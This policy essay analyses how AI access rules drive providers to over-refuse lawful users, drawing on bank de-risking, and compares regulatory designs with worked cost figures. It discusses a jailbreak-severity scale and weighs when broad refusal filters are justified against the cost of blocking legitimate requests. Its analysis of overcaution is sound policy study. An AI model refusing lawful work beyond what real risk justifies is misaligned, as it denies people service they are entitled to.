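President Trump's "fair banking" order of August 2025 told regulators to stop banks from refusing customers for their politics, religion or lawful business. According to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency then removed "reputation risk" from its examiner guidance, and the FDIC planned to forbid examiners from pressing banks to close accounts on such grounds. The consultancy also warns banks that examiners may no longer accept closing an account automatically after three suspicious-activity reports.

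There is no evidence yet that customers have regained access because of the order. Even if they do, part of the gain will have little to do with unclear rules, because some banks had refused lawful industries for their own reasons. The administration's treatment of charities has also worked against the order's aim. The Charity & Security Network describes a series of official actions in 2025 that treated large parts of the non-profit sector as possible supporters of terrorism. That October, a large foundation paused its grants to US charities because it was unsure about American policy towards foreign funders.

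In February 2025, FATF changed its standards to require countries to allow lighter checks where the risk is low. It also stopped treating customers whom a bank never meets in person as potentially high-risk if the bank has suitable safeguards. New guidance followed in June, but it is not binding, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates guidance paper on anti money laundering and terrorist financing measures* (2025) notes.

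Whether this helps will depend on how bank examiners apply it. In *FATF's Revised Inclusion Guidance*, CGAP, a financial-inclusion group based at the World Bank, complained that the draft guidance gave banks too few examples of low-risk customers and left unclear what a supervisor should do about a bank whose checks were too strict. CGAP welcomed the final version in *Revised FATF Guidance on Inclusion Finalized* but still had concerns about FATF's new rules on international transfers. No figures yet show whether more people have got accounts as a result of the guidance.

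### Eight designs for AI access rules

People who write rules for AI providers can choose from at least eight designs. Each changes a different part of the calculation that led the provider in the earlier example to close 10,000 accounts, about 9,990 of them lawful.

| Design | What it changes for the provider | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric threshold | How many customers it must check | Evasion just under the threshold |
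| List of approved users | The cost of checking listed users and the risk of serving them | The list goes out of date |
| Safe harbour for stated checks | The expected penalty for a missed case | Firms tick boxes |
| Shared identity verification | The cost of checks | One error can follow a person everywhere |
| Notice and time to comply | The cost of building checks, and whether it can build them at all | The danger continues in the meantime |
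| Published reasons with appeal | The cost of a wrong refusal | Staff time, and hints for attackers |
| Capped penalties | The size of the largest penalty | Less reason to be careful |
| Duty to serve | The cost of leaving | Unprofitable or suspicious customers are harder to drop |

Six of these measures make it cheaper or safer for firms to serve people, but only appeals and a duty to serve make it more expensive to refuse them.

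### Rerunning the example

In the original example, the checks cost $500,000 plus $30 per customer. The provider leaves because the one prohibited customer who gets through costs it an average of $1.59 million.

Suppose the government now adds a safe harbour. It publishes a list of more thorough checks, which cost $50 per customer, and promises not to penalise a provider that carries them out. Assume a one-in-ten chance that the provider makes a paperwork mistake and loses this protection in the case it misses.

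Alternatively, suppose the government leaves the penalty unchanged but approves a shared verification service. The service checks a person's documents once and then confirms to any AI provider that the person may use a model. Joining costs a provider $50,000, and each confirmation costs $10.

| | Original rule | Safe harbour | Shared verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit before checks | $2.00m | $2.00m | $2.00m |
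| Cost of checks | $0.80m | $1.00m | $0.15m |
| Expected penalties | $1.59m | $0.16m | $1.59m |
| Result | $0.39m loss | $0.84m profit | $0.26m profit |
| Smallest group worth serving | About 45,000 | About 3,700 | About 1,600 |

Either change would keep the accounts open. Shared verification helps very small groups more because it almost removes the fixed cost, but it does not reduce fear of the penalty. If the provider's lawyers put the chance of a $15 million penalty at 20% instead of 10%, the provider would lose $1.2 million with shared verification and leave again. With the safe harbour, it would still make about $0.7 million. A government that expects its penalties to frighten firms should therefore start with the safe harbour.

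The drawback of a safe harbour is that a provider has little legal reason to look beyond the listed checks, even if a customer who passed them with a forged passport then spends a week asking about power stations. The government could remove the protection from a provider that actually knew a customer was prohibited. Removing it from a provider that "should have known" as well would bring back most of the original uncertainty, because providers cannot predict what an official will think was obvious.

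With a shared verification service, a single mistake or theft can do more damage. If the service misreads a woman's passport, every provider that uses the service may refuse her, whereas today she could try another company. A break-in could also expose millions of people's documents, so the service should pass on only a yes or no and keep as little data as possible. *‘De-Risking’, De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* recommends collaborative checks for banks because they lower costs, but it does not measure how many customers they would bring back.

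### Thresholds and lists

A numeric threshold spares small customers both the checks and the refusals. If 9,000 of the 10,000 accounts fell below it, the provider could earn $1.8 million from them without checking anyone, even if it dropped the rest. But if prohibited customers are spread evenly across accounts, about nine of the ten prohibited customers would also fall below the threshold. The threshold is therefore acceptable only if small customers can do little harm.

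Cloud companies can often tell whether a rule based on computing power covers a customer. Egan and Heim propose customer checks for anyone who uses as much computing power as it took to train the most advanced models, a threshold that only a handful of projects would have crossed in 2023. Cloud companies already bill by the hour for each chip, so they could calculate a customer's total without looking at the customer's data. A usage threshold would work much less well for chatbots, because a single question that takes little computing power to answer can be dangerous.

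Customers will also try to stay under the threshold. Congress eventually made it a crime to split up cash deposits to avoid the $10,000 reporting threshold. Similarly, if the threshold for renting chips were 1,000, an AI company could rent 900 from each of three providers. The providers could catch this by comparing customers, but competition law may restrict what rivals can share. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on such sharing. They also recommend reviewing the threshold regularly, since better training methods let developers build the same model with less computing.

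The chip sellers' reported reaction to the November rule suggests that an exact number may not be enough to prevent over-compliance. A threshold works best if the firm bound by it can itself measure the quantity, which the sellers could not do.

A list of approved users avoids this problem, because a provider only has to compare names. Commerce used one in its letter of June 26, which let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to named organisations without sorting their staff by nationality. But lists go out of date. A security firm founded in July would not be on a list drawn up in June, and a listed company that later came under Chinese ownership might stay on it for months. A government official also has to decide whom to add, and has the same reason to refuse as the compliance analyst in the earlier example. A published deadline for deciding on applications would help, as would a rule giving applicants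 provisional access if officials miss it.

### Time, reasons and appeals

In January 2024 the US government announced sanctions on Yemen's Houthi movement 30 days before they took effect. Officials used the time to prepare exemptions for aid and to talk to the firms that deliver it. Debarre reports that people in the field considered the delay critical, but nobody has compared these sanctions with similar ones that came without warning.

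Anthropic had only a few hours to comply in June. With 30 days, it could have collected written confirmations from its Mythos partners and built some sort of citizenship check for Fable 5. But an attacker would have had the same 30 days. A government could address this by requiring the provider to block the dangerous type of request for all users immediately, and allowing a month for any rule about who the users are. A classifier can block these requests without knowing anyone's nationality.

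Appeals are more useful when staff decide case by case than when a provider leaves a country, because a provider that leaves has already decided that the whole group is not worth the trouble. *‘De-Risking’, De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* suggests that supervisors review why a bank refused particular customers and whether it had good data. An AI regulator could examine 200 refusals a year from each large provider and publish how many it thought were wrong. An analyst who refuses everyone would then also run some risk. The provider could give the regulator its full reasons without publishing details that would help attackers avoid detection.

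### Capped penalties and a duty to serve

Capping the largest penalty at $10 million instead of $15 million would turn the provider's loss in the example into a profit of about $0.1 million. A lower cap would leave a larger margin but might make the provider careless. Banks in the United States largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, as Egan and Heim recount. The episode suggests that firms need some fear of punishment, but that penalties need not reach billions of dollars to create it. The cap should not cover a provider that breaks the rule on purpose, since it could then treat the penalty as a cost of serving a profitable customer.

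A duty to serve would keep the existing penalty and add a fine for leaving. In the example, a fine of about $40 for each lawful customer the provider refused would make staying cheaper than leaving. If only one in ten of those customers complained, the fine would have to be about $400 to have the same effect.

Such a duty for AI might resemble the EU's rules on basic bank accounts. A provider might have to offer a less capable model to everyone in a country where it operates, unless it had specific evidence against a particular person, and could keep stricter conditions for its most powerful model. As with bank accounts, the effect would depend largely on how wide the security exception is. Providers will use a wide exception whenever they are in doubt, but a narrow one may require them to keep serving someone they reasonably suspect.

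An AI provider can also leave a small country by changing a setting, whereas a bank with 300 branches in Hungary can't easily leave. If a duty to serve made 10,000 customers unprofitable, the provider could therefore withdraw, and those customers would lose the service. It would be safer to combine the duty with a safe harbour, so that the provider doesn't have to choose between a fine for refusing people and a much larger one for accepting them.

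### What are companies, critics and officials proposing?

When the June controls ended, Anthropic called for legislation on advanced AI that would apply equally to all leading developers, and for a "durable, transparent process" for government involvement in releases. Such a law could provide for the notice and reasons that the June letter lacked. But Anthropic's post did not propose a notice period, a maximum penalty or a right of appeal, the details that would most affect how cautious providers are. The company also has an interest in rules that bind its competitors.

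Its more detailed proposal is a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, because neither companies nor governments had an agreed way to decide which jailbreaks needed urgent action. The scale has four parts:

- capability gain, or how much further the jailbreak takes someone than tools they could already get;
- breadth, or how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
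- ease of weaponisation, or how little skill and effort it takes to turn the result into a real attack;
- discoverability, or how easily someone could find the technique.

Amazon's technique would score low on the first part of the scale, since Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. If officials and the company had agreed on the scale beforehand, they could at least have debated the score rather than whether the model was a cyber weapon.

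The June proposal had no formula for combining the four scores, and a simple sum would be misleading. Suppose each score runs from 1 to 5. A one-line trick that anyone can find online gets a model to write ordinary phishing emails, which dozens of free models will also write. It scores 1 for capability gain, 2 for breadth and 5 for each of the others, or 13 in total. A second technique takes an expert three weeks to develop but produces a new way to shut down a power grid. It scores 5, 2, 1 and 1, or 9 in total, so the sum ranks the phishing trick higher. A better version would treat a low capability gain as a reason to stop, whatever the other scores are.

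Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how fast to respond, and promises to start work on a fix immediately in the worst cases. A government could also use it to decide how much notice to give, perhaps 30 days for a minor jailbreak and none for the most serious. Someone outside the company would then have to do the scoring, and they would need the same freedom to publish that outside experts would need to check Anthropic's claims about Mythos.

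Reddie doubts that export controls can govern access to a model, because lawmakers designed them for things that cross borders. He favours several layers of protection, including technical safeguards, monitoring, user vetting and government oversight. He thinks these should aim to make misuse harder, since nobody can eliminate it. He also asks how much diligence the government expects from firms and how much imperfection it will accept. A safe harbour would answer both questions. Without one, adding more layers would give providers more ways to fall short.

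The administration has mostly relied on agreements with individual companies. The minimum standards due in January under its accord with AI companies could become the list of checks for a safe harbour if they are specific enough. But a provider that met a voluntary standard could still face penalties under export law unless Commerce promised otherwise.

### When is overshooting worth it?

All eight designs rest on the assumption that refusing lawful users does serious harm. For the most dangerous requests, that harm may be justified. Suppose one request in ten million would lead to $10 billion of harm. The expected harm per request is then $1,000, so blocking all of them is worthwhile if the average request is worth less than that to the user and everyone else combined. Few questions to a chatbot are worth that much, so on these numbers a provider should block almost ten million harmless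 requests to stop one harmful one.

This is a strong argument for a broad filter on help with biological weapons, where one successful attack could kill a great many people and most users lose little if the model won't answer. It holds as long as the estimate of the danger is about right, the filter prevents the harm, and no less burdensome measure would be enough.

The estimate is easy to get wrong. If a model receives a million requests of some type each day, a risk of one in ten million per request would mean a $10 billion disaster every ten days, which everyone would notice. If the true rate were one such disaster in ten years, the expected harm would be only about $2.70 per request, and a filter that delayed a programmer by ten minutes would do more harm than it prevented. The figure of $1,000 in expected harm per request can therefore apply only to a narrow and unusually dangerous type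 of request.

Blocking also achieves much less if the same help is freely available elsewhere. If 19 out of 20 attackers would get the answer from another model, the block prevents $50 of expected harm per request instead of $1,000. According to Anthropic, the same help was freely available for the flaws in Amazon's report. That would not have justified releasing all of Fable 5's other abilities without safeguards, because some of them may have had no substitute.

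In cybersecurity, answering harmless requests can also help prevent disasters. If one request in five million let a defender stop a $10 billion attack, the average request would be worth $2,000. Blocking all requests to avoid an expected harm of $1,000 each would therefore make everyone less safe. Checking who is asking may be better. An identity check that cost $30 per request and stopped nine out of ten attackers would remove $900 of that expected harm and still let nearly all defenders through.

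The argument also depends on what people ask, so it gives little support to blocking users by nationality. A French engineer's questions about a spreadsheet have almost no chance of causing $10 billion of harm. Blocking them makes no one safer and leaves the public less willing to accept restrictions.

Even where a wide safety margin is justified, an unclear rule is a poor way to get one, because it may lead to more breaches as well as more caution. Legislators could instead write the margin into the rule. For example, they could forbid public models from helping with attacks on power-grid equipment and list the similar but harmless requests that providers should also block. Engineers who test power grids would then know that they need verified access, and providers would know that they can answer all other requests.
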